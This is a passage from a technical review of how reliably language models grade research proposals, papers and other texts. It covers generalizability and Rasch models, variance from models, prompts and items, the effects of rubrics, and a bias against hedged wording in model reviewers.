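Generalizability theory usually treats grades as ordinary numbers, so the step from 1 to 2 counts the same as the step from 4 to 5. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this acceptable for scales with at least five roughly evenly spaced grades. Item response theory drops the assumption by modeling the probability of each grade. Each proposal has an underlying quality, and each grader has thresholds on that quality scale that separate one grade from the next. A model that rarely awards a 5 has a high threshold for that grade.

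The many-facet Rasch model is a simple version. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to human and model ratings of summaries on several criteria. For the choice between a 3 and a 4, it has the form:

log(P(4) ÷ P(3)) = quality − grader's severity − criterion's difficulty − threshold

Suppose quality is 1.0, severity 0.5, difficulty 0 and the threshold 0.2. The right side is then 0.3, so a 4 is 1.35 times as likely as a 3. If the grader's severity is 1.5 instead, a 4 is half as likely as a 3. Because the model includes severity, it can correct each proposal's estimated quality for the severity of its grader, even if different graders handled different proposals.

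That correction removes harshness but not disagreement about particular proposals. In the invented example, harshness accounts for 0.10 of the variance and the item-by-model interaction for 0.20. The basic Rasch model has no term for the interaction, which shows up only as grades that fit poorly. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that Rasch practitioners expect the data to fit the model and do not add terms to suit the data. This rule is sensible when a test designer can discard bad questions, but a lab that wants to know how often graders disagree about particular proposals needs to measure the misfit.

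Choi and colleagues use a more flexible version, the graded response model:

P(grade ≥ *k*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(θ − β*ₖ*)))

Here θ is the quality of the item, βₖ is the threshold for grade *k*, and α measures how sharply the grades respond to quality. Each version of the prompt gets its own α and thresholds, but all versions share the same θ. The researchers fitted the model to seven language models that graded summaries, chatbot answers and images. They checked whether small changes to the prompt changed the grading, and how much of the variance in estimated quality came from real differences between items rather than uncertainty in the estimates. No language model passed both checks on every criterion.

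Choi and colleagues interpret a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that reliability also depends on how much the graded samples differ, and one of Choi and colleagues' results supports this. When the seven models judged whether chatbot replies were understandable, their reliabilities were all between 0.34 and 0.53, although most did much better on other criteria. The criterion allowed only two grades, and if nearly all the replies were understandable, even an excellent grader would have found little difference between them.

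Stanford AIMS Lab describes a model that combines the two approaches, with thresholds for the grades and separate variance components for items, graders and their interactions. It suits research grades well in principle, but estimating the thresholds requires enough examples of every grade, and many language model graders rarely use the ends of the scale.

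## How much variance comes from the model, the prompt, the item and chance?

In the studies that have measured it, changing the model usually changes grades far more than rewording the prompt does. Some models are harsher than others, and models also disagree about particular items. The share of variance from each source differs widely across the materials studied, which include safety judgments, company transcripts and exam essays. No published study appears to have measured these shares for research proposals or papers.

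### The measured shares

Messing varied the most conditions. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) judged 141 AI systems' answers to questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate as safe or unsafe. Each model judged every answer eight times with each combination of five prompt wordings and three temperatures, for a total of about 51,000 judgments. The same models also judged how conservative 150 texts were, both on a scale from 1 to 5 and by comparing texts in pairs.

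Three other studies varied fewer conditions. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026) had models from seven companies score transcripts of 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers answer analysts' questions. The models scored each transcript on 13 measures, such as sentiment and clarity, using the same prompts and a temperature of zero. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared seven models with two trained examiners on 120 essays by 30 students of Chinese. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models score two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per answer.

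| Material | Study | Conditions varied | Items | Model harshness | Item × model | Prompt | Run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | Messing | 3 models, 5 prompts, 3 temperatures, 8 runs | 22% | left out | 44% | 4% | 28% |
| Conservatism, 1–5 scale | Messing | Same as above | 72% | 2% | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Conservatism, in pairs | Messing | Same as above | 13% | 21% | 30% | 4% | 31% |
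| Earnings calls | Boustanifar and Mansouri | 7 models | 34% | 33% | 32%, with run noise | – | – |
| Exam essays, stories | Song and colleagues | 7 models | 48% | 11% | 41%, with run noise | – | – |
| Exam essays, emails | Song and colleagues | 7 models | 56% | 14% | 30%, with run noise | – | – |
| Answers to 29 questions | Yagubyan | 2 models, 50 runs | 55% | – | – | – | 45% |

A dash means the study did not separate that source of variance. The essay shares are calculated from Song and colleagues' variance components and apply to essays on the same task. The earnings-call shares are averages over the 13 measures.

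If harshness is left out, the shares give the generalizability coefficient for a single model call, which is 0.22 for the safety judgments and about 0.75 for the conservatism ratings. For the earnings calls it is 34.4 ÷ (34.4 + 32.2) = 0.52, the same as the average rank correlation between two models' scores. For the essays it is 0.54 for stories and 0.65 for emails. The figures for earnings calls and essays are probably too high because those studies didn't vary the prompt wording, which inflates the item share.

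Another version of Messing's paper also gives 44% for the safety data, but there it is the share of uncertainty in the benchmark's average score that comes from differences in the models' harshness. Averaging over 141 answers cancels most of the run noise and much of the disagreement about individual answers, but not a model's general harshness. Someone grading individual proposals needs the shares for single judgments, which are in the table.

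### Disagreement about particular items

The item-by-model interaction is large in most of the table. One earnings call shows how it can arise. In November 2024, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed how import tariffs might affect prices. OpenAI's model gave the call a political risk score of 0.75 and cited the tariffs. Alibaba's model also mentioned the tariffs but gave a score of zero because it did not classify them as political risk. Since both models mentioned the tariffs, asking them to read more carefully would not have helped.

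Part of that gap arose because some models scored more harshly overall. Alibaba's and Anthropic's models scored political risk as exactly zero in more than 99% of calls, while the other five gave scores above zero in 12% to 42% of calls. Boustanifar and Mansouri dropped the two models from their analysis of political risk because nearly constant scores can't be used to rank anything. The choice is reasonable, but their results therefore understate how much the seven models disagreed about this measure.

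Pairwise comparisons do not remove differences between models. In Messing's comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the text labeled A only 5% to 15% of the time, depending on the prompt and temperature, while Gemini chose it 55% to 71% of the time. So much of the 21% attributed to harshness in that row is a preference for one label. Messing warns that the two formats also posed the question differently, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of comparing in pairs. Still, the result is a good reason to check whether a pairwise grader favors one position.

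Trained examiners disagreed less than models about the exam essays. The combined variance from disagreement about particular essays and from chance was about three times as large for the models as for the examiners (0.41 against 0.13 for stories, 0.42 against 0.14 for emails). The comparison is weak evidence about current models, since the seven models tested included GPT-3.5 and the newest were o1 and Gemini 2.0. It also used two examiners who already worked on that exam, and shared training can make examiners agree.

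Weak models might also explain the disagreement in the safety data, because Messing's three judges differed in ability. To test this, Messing had three groups of models judge 24 of the safety items:

| Judges | Items | Item × model | Run noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 52% | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 26% | 61% | 9% |
| Three open-weight models | 47% | 28% | 24% |

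The strongest models disagreed the most, which Messing takes as proof that differences in ability don't explain the disagreement. That conclusion is probably right, but the 61% is imprecise. The original judges' interaction accounted for 44% of the variance on all 141 answers but only 24% on these 24, so the choice of answers can change the share considerably. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that newer frontier models disagreed somewhat less than older, cheaper ones, though a substantial gap remained. It is unclear whether better models agree more, but neither study suggests that using them eliminates the disagreement.

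Models' stated confidence does not identify the dependable scores either. In the earnings-call study, about 30% of all scores had a confidence of exactly 0.80. Keeping only the calls on which both models in a pair were at or above their own median confidence lowered their average correlation from 0.52 to 0.48, and the strictest cutoff lowered it to 0.33. The correlation may have fallen because models are more often confident on calls that are alike, but high confidence still did not identify scores on which the models agreed.

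### How the items change the shares

The judges called 94% of the safety answers safe. Nearly all the disagreement came from a few borderline answers, such as refusals that may not have been firm enough, because an answer that every model calls safe every time adds none. The size of the interaction therefore depends on how many borderline answers the pool contains, and its share of the variance also depends on how much the remaining answers differ.

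In the invented example below, three models judge 100 answers. The models are equally harsh and have no run noise, but they disagree about nine answers in each pool.

| | Mostly safe pool | Balanced pool |
|---|---|---|
| All three models say safe | 88 | 44 |
| All three models say unsafe | 3 | 47 |
| One model says unsafe | 9 | 9 |
| Share of verdicts that are "safe" | 94% | 50% |
| Variance from items | 47% | 88% |
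| Variance from item × model | 53% | 12% |

The interaction has the same variance in both pools. Its share falls from 53% to 12% only because the second pool has many more clearly unsafe answers, which adds to the variance between items. A funder that accepts one proposal in twenty has a pool like the first. Nearly every verdict is a rejection, and disagreement about a few promising proposals can make up most of the variance.

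The variance shares also depend on the scale. When Messing reanalyzed the safety data in log-odds, the interaction's share rose from 44% to 87%. Log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale, so the step from 98% to 99% counts about 18 times as much as the step from 50% to 51%. With so many answers near the safe end, small differences between models become large. The interaction is the largest component on both scales, which supports the claim that judges disagree about particular answers. Neither percentage is a fixed property of the judges, and Messing advises against applying the exact figures to data with a different base rate.

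The shares of variance change with the question, even when the models and texts are the same. In the earnings calls, differences between transcripts accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores but only 13% of the variance in integrity scores. Messing suggests that item differences dominate when answers are verifiable, and that disagreement between judges dominates when the question is subjective. The conservatism ratings don't fit this well, since 72% of their variance came from the texts. Models seem able to agree on a subjective quality if they have learned similar ideas of it.

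Models can disagree even on a precisely defined measure. The lowest share for transcripts, 4%, was for a measure defined as the number of specific terms, such as names, dates and amounts of money, divided by the number of words. The models' median counts ranged from 12 to 100. The text lengths implied by two models' answers were about a tenth of the real lengths, while those implied by another's were more than twice the real lengths. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the true word counts, the average correlation between models rose from 0.23 to 0.47. Much of the disagreement therefore came from counting words, which a simple program does better.

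It is less clear whether items that divide models also divide people. In another of Messing's tests, nine people and three models classified 50 responses about state institutions. The models always matched the human majority on the third of responses where their verdicts varied least across prompts, models and temperatures, but only 55% of the time on the third where they varied most. But in the earnings calls, disagreement between models did not predict disagreement among analysts or unusual trading afterwards. Variation between models can help a lab decide which grades a person should check, but it is poor evidence that experts would find the same items difficult.

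### How much is chance?

Run noise accounts for 9% to 45% of the variance in the table, but it can be zero. In a pilot, Zhu had a model grade 20 answers twice, and no score changed. The reliability coefficient was therefore 1.000, which shows that the grader was consistent but not that it was accurate.

Yagubyan's 45% comes from an unusual set of items. The study deliberately paired good answers of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The noise between runs had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, close to the spread between the questions' average scores. If that spread had been 1.5 points, the same noise would have made up only 14% of the variance.

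The 45% also seems too high even for these answers. The study's own intraclass correlations imply that noise was 42% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini, so a fair average can't be above 42%. The study got 45% by pooling the scores and splitting their variance into variance between questions and variance within them. Scores for one question can differ because the two answers or the two models differ, and the study may have counted some of those differences as noise.

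Chance affects some items much more than others, which an average can hide. When Yagubyan asked the models which of the two answers was better, an average of 13.6% of runs went against the majority verdict for that question. The average was 2.9% on 14 of the 29 questions and 23.6% on the other 15. Yagubyan sorted the questions by this same measure, which exaggerates the contrast, but each model gave the same verdict in every run on at least eight questions. Messing found similar differences between topics, with the variance from run noise about 30 times as large for answers about sex crimes as for answers containing specialized advice.

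Temperature also affects noise. In Yagubyan's study, setting it to zero cut the rate of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Messing's noise shares are averages over three temperatures, including zero, so they probably understate the noise at ordinary settings.

### Why rewording the prompt seems to matter so little

In all three of Messing's breakdowns, the effect of prompt wording on particular items accounted for only 3% to 4% of the variance. The general effect of wording, which raises or lowers all grades, accounted for less than about 1%. But a language model wrote the alternative prompts by paraphrasing one instruction, just as "Is this post hateful?" might become "Does this contain hate speech?" Prompts written independently by several researchers would probably differ more, so Messing treats the estimate as a lower bound.

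A variance component grows with the square of the differences it measures. If the wordings had moved each grade twice as far, their component would have been four times as large, and their share of the total would have risen from 4% to 14% (16 ÷ 112). The small share is therefore good evidence that close paraphrases hardly matter, but not that a lab can write its prompt however it likes.

Yagubyan compared two prompts that differed somewhat more. One told the model to be an impartial judge, and the other asked for a fair evaluation and added step-by-step instructions. Each model judged ten questions 20 times with each prompt, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and question. Chance could explain some of those changes, because a majority of 20 runs is unstable when a model is almost evenly split. Yagubyan did not compare two batches of runs from the same prompt,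 which would show how many changes to expect from chance.

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, 16 models rated transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, using three prompting strategies. The researchers compared each rating with how much the teacher's students had learned and squared the difference. The model accounted for 7% of the variance in these squared errors, and the general effect of the prompting strategy accounted for 2%. These figures are easy to misread as shares of the variance in the ratings themselves.

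A prompt can change ratings considerably without changing squared errors. If one prompt leads to a rating one standard deviation too high and another leads to a rating of the same class one standard deviation too low, the ratings are two standard deviations apart, but both squared errors are 1. The 2% therefore means that no strategy was consistently more accurate than the others, but the strategies may still have produced different ratings.

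The prompt's share of the variance is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0% to 58%, because the study compared only three prompting strategies. The three-way interaction between model, prompt and transcript accounted for 14% of the variance, so the strategy did affect how wrong particular models were about particular lessons.

Larger changes to the prompt have larger effects, as with the strict prompt in SoundnessBench and the longer and shorter prompts in PRAIB. These prompts set different standards or gave different amounts of guidance, so they count as different instruments under Messing's rule. A lab that fixes the task and the standard can probably ignore small changes in wording, but it still has to justify both.

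### Do the shares apply to research?

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) comes closest to a full breakdown for research. Six models reviewed 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to computational linguistics conferences. Every model reviewed each paper with five prompts, and the four open-weight models did so three times. The data could be used to estimate most of the components in the table, but the paper's main results are average errors and correlations.

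Those results do show that the prompt can matter. The shortest of the five prompts asked only for a review in a certain format, while others gave the acceptance rate or the venue's guidelines, or told the model to act as a senior expert. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4-mini's overall score differed from the average human score by 0.88 points on a 1-to-5 scale when averaged over all five prompts, and by 0.58 points with its best prompt. Hatzel and colleagues picked the best prompt after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in its favor, but a difference of 0.3 points is large on a scale with half-point steps.

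The prompt may have changed how GPT-5.4 ranked the items as well as how harshly it scored them. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.25 with human scores across the five prompts, and 0.38 under the best prompt. These correlations overstate agreement because they use whichever human review was closest to the model's score, but they are still useful for comparing prompts because the same method was used for each one.

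By contrast, repeating the reviews hardly changed the average errors, whose standard deviation across runs was at most 0.04 points. Individual papers' scores could still vary much more between runs, because averaging cancels most of the run noise. If that noise moved each paper's score by half a point, it would move an average over 984 papers by only about 0.5 ÷ √984, or 0.016 points. A prompt that makes a model more lenient raises every paper's score, so averaging does not remove its effect. Comparing the effects of the prompt and run noise fairly would require the variance in individual papers' scores.

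For papers, the correlation of 0.49 between the reviewing agents built on GPT-5.1 and Claude is close to the table's coefficients of 0.52 for earnings calls and 0.54 for exam stories, although two agents can't represent models in general.

Applying the table's shares to research assumes that research items vary as much, relative to grader disagreement, as the items in those studies did. Proposals that have already passed a filter probably vary less, which would shrink the item share. Applying the shares also assumes that research quality is about as ambiguous as the trait graded in the original study. For the earnings calls, the item share ranged from 4% to 74% depending on the trait, with the same models and texts, and there is no obvious way to tell whether novelty or importance is more like sentiment or integrity.

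Another difference is that Messing's judges replied with a single number or letter, while graders of research usually write out their reasons and may reason at length first. Long reasoning could add run noise, or it could help a model correct a poor first impression. Messing did not test open-ended reasoning and lists variance from reasoning as a problem for later work. Most of the models in the table are also small or old by current standards.

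If a lab used the coefficient of 0.22 from the safety judgments in the formula for ranking pairs, it would expect a single call to put two proposals in the right order 66% of the time. If it used the 0.75 from the conservatism ratings, it would expect 83%. Both coefficients come from the same three models, so a lab has to run the G study on its own proposals to know how reliably a model ranks them.

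## How much does the rubric change the grade?

A rubric can matter more than prompt wording because it defines what counts as good. Messing's small shares for prompt wording don't cover a change of rubric, since every wording in that study asked for the same judgment on the same scale. On TASTE, 19 models averaged 52% accuracy with the researchers' rubric and 47% without it. In other experiments, clearer or more detailed rubrics sometimes made graders more consistent, but the more consistent graders did not always agree more with experts.

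### What a rubric does

A rubric names the criteria, so graders at least look for the same qualities. It also describes the levels of the scale, which mainly affects how harsh the grades are. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) distinguish holistic rubrics, where the grader applies all the criteria in one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, where the grader scores each criterion separately.

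An analytic rubric needs weights to turn those scores into one grade. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, a tool for writing rubrics, use a weighted sum:

overall score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ) ÷ *L*

Here *s* is the level reached on each criterion, *w* is its weight as a percentage, and *L* is the number of levels. In the paper's example, a text reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5 on criteria weighted 25%, 20%, 30% and 25%, so it scores 56 out of 100.

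Under the TASTE rubric, researchers average their views of the research direction and the approach, unless one of the two matters more in that area of research. Two researchers can therefore disagree about the weights, as peer reviewers do, and still follow the rubric.

Splitting a judgment into small checks can nearly eliminate variation between runs. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 made 510 such checks five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. But small checks can agree less with people than a single overall score does. Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how well responses followed instructions, and measured its agreement with people using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how two graders order pairs. Agreement was 0.54 for a single overall score and 0.46 for a series of yes-or-no questions asked in separate queries.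 When the model answered all the questions in one query, agreement fell to 0.17, and its answers were heavily skewed toward yes.

### One rubric or one of many

A funder that has published its criteria and weights can treat its rubric as a fixed facet, because it only wants to know how good proposals are by those criteria. Grading by other criteria would be unfair to applicants.

By contrast, when a lab wants to find the most valuable proposals, its rubric is only one of several equally defensible ones that people could have written. If another of these would have ranked the proposals differently, that difference is error. A study that uses only one rubric can't detect this error, which is another case of the "problem of one".

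A lab could measure how much the rubric changes the grade by asking several people to write rubrics from the same brief, then grading the same proposals with each one. No published study appears to have done this for research proposals. Even one person might write several versions of a rubric. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which people added, split and revised their criteria as they saw more of the outputs they were judging.

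### The researchers' rubric in TASTE

Baig and colleagues tested models with the researchers' rubric, with examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments, with both, and with neither. The table gives accuracy for five leading models and the average for all 19.

| | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
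| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Average of 19 models | 47% | 52% | 54% | 55% |

The rubric seems to help Fable 5 far more than Kimi K3, but Fable 5's gain of 14 points amounts to only 13 of the 92 pairs. Across all 19 models, the change ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 15, with a standard deviation of 5.6. Chance would produce about that much spread if the rubric helped every model equally and each model changed its verdict on 27 pairs. The average gain of 4.5 points is better evidence that the rubric helps, since 15 of the 19 models improved. That average is still uncertain because all the models judged the same pairs, many of which involve the same few proposals.

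The gain also doesn't show that the rubric improved the models' judgment of research. The researchers had instructions to overlook a poor choice of dataset and to penalize repeats of well-known papers, so a model without the rubric could judge research well by other standards and still lose points. The models also didn't follow all of the rubric, since they kept rewarding proposals for answering their motivating questions.

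Examples had less predictable effects. Without the rubric, they raised the accuracy of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 from 48% to 65% but lowered that of Opus 5 from 46% to 35%. Adding examples to a prompt that contained the rubric helped 12 models, hurt six and left one unchanged.

Examples worked better in essay grading than in TASTE. Huynh and colleagues gave GPT-4o three sample essays, of high, medium and low quality, and some extra context. On one set of essays, its agreement with human scores for word choice rose from 0.45 to 0.55. The samples answered the same question as the essay being graded and covered the whole scale. The TASTE examples were about other research questions and recorded individual researchers' opinions, which models used to guess each person's tastes.

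### Rubrics that models write

Writing a rubric takes expertise, so developers often have a model do it. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write rubrics for four kinds of text and then apply them. Of the four, summaries of biomedical papers were the closest to research. Most of the models' criteria matched criteria people had written for the same texts, though the match was weaker for the biomedical summaries.

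Each model scored the texts with the rubric alone and again with examples added. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.71 under model-written rubrics and 0.76 under human-written ones. Siro and colleagues conclude that models interpret their own rubrics better than human ones, but these figures are weak evidence for the opposite.

Agreement depended much more on what was being graded than on who wrote the rubric. When different models applied a rubric written by Llama to chatbot dialogue, the intraclass correlation between their scores was 0.73 to 0.81, depending on the criterion. For the biomedical summaries, it was −0.02 to 0.19. Even with human-written rubrics, the models' scores for these summaries correlated with human scores at only −0.09 to 0.30. The models were from 2024 or, at the latest, 2025, so newer ones may do better on technical material.

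A model can write a more specific rubric if it has a source. Goel and colleagues had a model extract checklists from published papers, and machine learning experts judged 84% of the items necessary for a good plan. But when three frontier models graded the plans under the experts' guidelines, their majority verdict had a kappa of only 0.30 with the experts' consensus. Even if every item on a checklist is necessary, the checklist may not determine which of two plans is better.

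Without such a source, the results are weaker. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model-written rubrics were usually generic and under-specified. It also found that rubrics that more closely resembled human-written ones did not always produce better grades, so checking a rubric's text is not enough without also testing the grades it produces.

### Requirements approved by a paper's author

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) went much further in breaking a judgment into small checks. For *PaperBench*, they tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine learning papers, and spent weeks on each rubric with one of that paper's authors. Each rubric is a tree that starts with replicating the paper's main contributions and divides this into smaller and smaller tasks. The branches end in pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 across the 20 papers, which an expert could each check in under 15 minutes.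 The score for a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it.

Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours, so a model did most of the grading. To test the model, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers themselves and treated their own verdicts as correct. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random verdicts, and cost $66 per attempt. They considered it less accurate than an expert but good enough to use in place of a person. Nobody appears to have published a later test of the same grader with newer models.

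*ResearchRubrics* (2025) has 2,593 criteria for grading reports by AI agents that search the web. Three models' F1 against human graders averaged 0.73 for yes-or-no verdicts, but 0.55 when graders could also give partial credit. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate good reports from bad ones. Part of the drop comes from adding a third grade, since guessing gets about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. Even after allowing for that, partial credit made agreement harder. The models covered 46% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement with two grades and 32% with three.

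Models can agree with experts as closely as experts agree with one another when they grade professional tasks against expert-written criteria. In *PRBench* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini had an average kappa of 0.60 with two experts, who had a kappa of 0.59 with each other. These graders only had to say whether a response met each criterion, because the experts who wrote the criteria had already decided what a good response should contain.

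### Does more detail help?

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) removed the parts of a rubric one at a time to separate their effects. Six model configurations graded the same answers to 12 exam questions under three conditions.

| What the grader had | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

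Once the graders had the official answer, the detailed criteria made no measurable difference to reliability. A research proposal has no official answer, so the closer comparison is with the exam's essays, for which the examiners publish no official answers. The average scores of essays by six different writers differed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the graders had a rubric with up to 26 levels or no guidance at all. Without human scores, Lin could not tell whether the essays were equally good or the graders failed to distinguish between them.

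Clearer wording can raise agreement between models without making them agree more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models grade news summaries and identified the parts of the rubric on which the models disagreed most. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote those parts. Krippendorff's alpha between the graders rose by 0.069, from 0.577. Rewriting the same number of other randomly chosen parts had little effect, so the choice of parts mattered. But agreement with expert ratings changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021), which rules out any large improvement.

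One possible explanation is that the rewriting replaced several readings of an unclear passage with the editor's own, which was no closer to the experts'. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, the same procedure did not clearly improve even the agreement between the models.

### Consistency and coverage

A detailed rubric may also produce consistent grades because it leaves out the hardest questions. PaperBench graders never have to decide whether a paper was worth replicating, since a leading conference had already singled out all 20. Goel and colleagues leave novelty and value to the person who sets the research goal. Importance, tractability and novelty were among the main sources of disagreement in TASTE, so dropping them should make agreement easier. Nobody seems to have tested this by removing importance and novelty from a research rubric and measuring the change in agreement.

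High agreement on a rubric that covers only part of a proposal's quality is weak evidence that models can tell which project matters most. Such a rubric can still be useful, because a reliable measure of part of the quality may be better than a noisy measure of all of it.

A reliable checklist that covers only part of a proposal's quality can track that quality better than a less reliable overall grade. Suppose quality is the sum of soundness and importance, which are unrelated and vary equally, and all grading errors are random. A checklist that measures only soundness, with a reliability of 0.90, has a correlation with quality of √(0.90 × 0.50) = 0.67. An overall grade that covers both, with a reliability of 0.35, has a correlation of √0.35 = 0.59.

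The result reverses if an earlier filter removes the unsound proposals and so halves the standard deviation of soundness. The table uses Dunlap's formula to turn the correlations into the chance of ranking two proposals correctly.

| | All proposals | Shortlist of sound proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist for soundness | 73% | 62% |
| Overall grade | 70% | 67% |

This supports using a checklist for the first round of filtering and leaving the final choice to graders who also consider importance. But that reasoning holds only if soundness and importance are unrelated. If the most important projects are also the hardest to plan, a checklist would tend to reject them in the first round.

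Novelty may be worth keeping in the rubric even if graders disagree about it, because in TASTE, models' answers about novelty predicted the researchers' preferences better than their answers about importance did.

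## Why can a consistent grader still be wrong?

A grader can rank proposals the same way every time because it applies the same bias every time. If every model in a panel shares that bias, generalizability theory counts it as signal, and adding more models makes the panel more consistent without removing the bias. One such bias seems to be against cautious wording, since six models all gave papers lower scores when the same findings were stated with more hedging.

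### A bias inside the item variance

In the invented example, differences between proposals account for 0.30 of the variance in grades. Suppose 0.18 of this comes from real quality and 0.12 from a liking for polished prose that every model has under every prompt. Suppose also that polish is unrelated to quality. Three models now grade each proposal once with each of two prompts, and averaging shrinks the error:

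error = 0.20 ÷ 3 + 0.03 ÷ 2 + 0.08 ÷ 6 + 0.25 ÷ 6 = 0.137

generalizability coefficient = 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.137) = 0.69

squared correlation with quality = 0.18 ÷ (0.30 + 0.137) = 0.41

The coefficient is close to the usual threshold for good reliability, but quality explains only 41% of the variance in the panel's grades. Adding graders to the panel helps only up to a point.

| | One call | Three models, two prompts | Unlimited models and prompts |
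|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.35 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Squared correlation with quality | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Chance of putting two proposals in order of quality | 65% | 72% | 78% |

Even the unlimited panel, which would never change its ranking, gets more than one pair in five wrong.

A G study of these grades can't isolate the 0.12. Each proposal comes in only one style, so the item component combines the effects of the proposal's quality and its polish. To separate them, an experimenter has to change a proposal's style without changing its content, which makes style a facet, like the model or the prompt.

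### The same papers in more cautious words

*Style over Substance?* ran this experiment on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways and was told not to change results, numbers, citations or technical terms. Two versions imitated the academic English of native and non-native speakers, without grammatical mistakes. The other two made the same claims with more or less confidence. For example, a task "poses a clear methodological challenge" in one version and "appears challenging" in the other. Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. A rating above 4.5 counted as acceptance.

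| Share of papers | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

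Gemma and Qwen scored nearly every paper well above the cutoff, so they rarely changed a decision. All six models gave the native and non-native versions almost identical scores.

Averaging over models would not remove this preference for the confident version, since all six share it. Averaging over prompts would not help much either. On a subset of 126 papers, Sonnet scored the confident version higher 9.0 times as often as it scored the cautious version higher. Under two shorter sets of instructions, the ratios were 8.8 and 7.4.

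Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise in a paper's score but not the bias from its style. Sonnet's average score was 4.58 for confident versions and 4.17 for cautious ones. If half the papers in a pool used each style, that gap would add (0.41 ÷ 2)² = 0.04 to the variance of the scores. Noise adds about 0.24 to the variance with a single run, but only about 0.04 when six runs are averaged. With more than six runs, style adds more variance than noise does.

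Model reviewers seem to penalize hedging, which fits the paper's results better than its own broader conclusion that they reward confident rhetoric. The cautious versions contain 13.6 hedges, such as "may" or "suggests", per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions above them. When words like "clearly" were added to the cautious versions, all three models that reviewed the new versions scored them lower still. Few real papers hedge as heavily as the cautious versions, so the decision changes in the table overstate how often wording determines the decision on an ordinary paper.

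Hedging changes what a paper claims, and a careful reader may reasonably give less credit for a weaker claim. An automatic measure of factual consistency was lowest for the cautious versions, at 0.895 out of 1, against 0.965 for the confident ones. But both versions reported the same results, and all six models still tended to give the confident ones higher marks for evidence. The experiment did not include human reviewers, so it doesn't show that models are more biased than people. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers' scores rose when a model rewrote a paper's text.

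### Why agreement with people can hide a bias

Sonnet had the most one-sided preference for confident versions, yet it also appeared to agree best with people. Its alignment with the average score from a paper's human reviewers was 0.882, compared with 0.835 for a single human reviewer, but a program that gave every paper a 4.3 would reach about 0.89.

The measure favors graders who stay near the average because it penalizes human reviewers for their individuality. A person's score differs from the other reviewers' average partly because of that person's own harshness, tastes and mistakes. A program that always gives the overall mean has none of these, and misses only because some papers are better than others. Let *Q* be the variance in the quality that reviewers agree on, *E* the variance of one reviewer's individual departures from it, and *m* the number of other reviewers. The average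 squared distance from their mean is then:

one human reviewer: *E* + *E* ÷ *m*

constant program: *Q* + *E* ÷ *m*

The program is closer when *Q* is smaller than *E*, which happens when a single reviewer's reliability is below 0.5. In most large studies of peer review, that reliability is between 0.2 and 0.4, so a program that doesn't read the papers would usually be closer than the reviewers. *Style over Substance?* uses plain distances instead of squared ones, but the comparison has the same result if the errors are roughly normal.

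Sonnet's scores contain information about the papers, since they separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.71. But the 0.882 is not evidence that Sonnet judges papers better than a person does, and a reader can't tell from it that rewording could change one decision in five.

### A preference for model-written work

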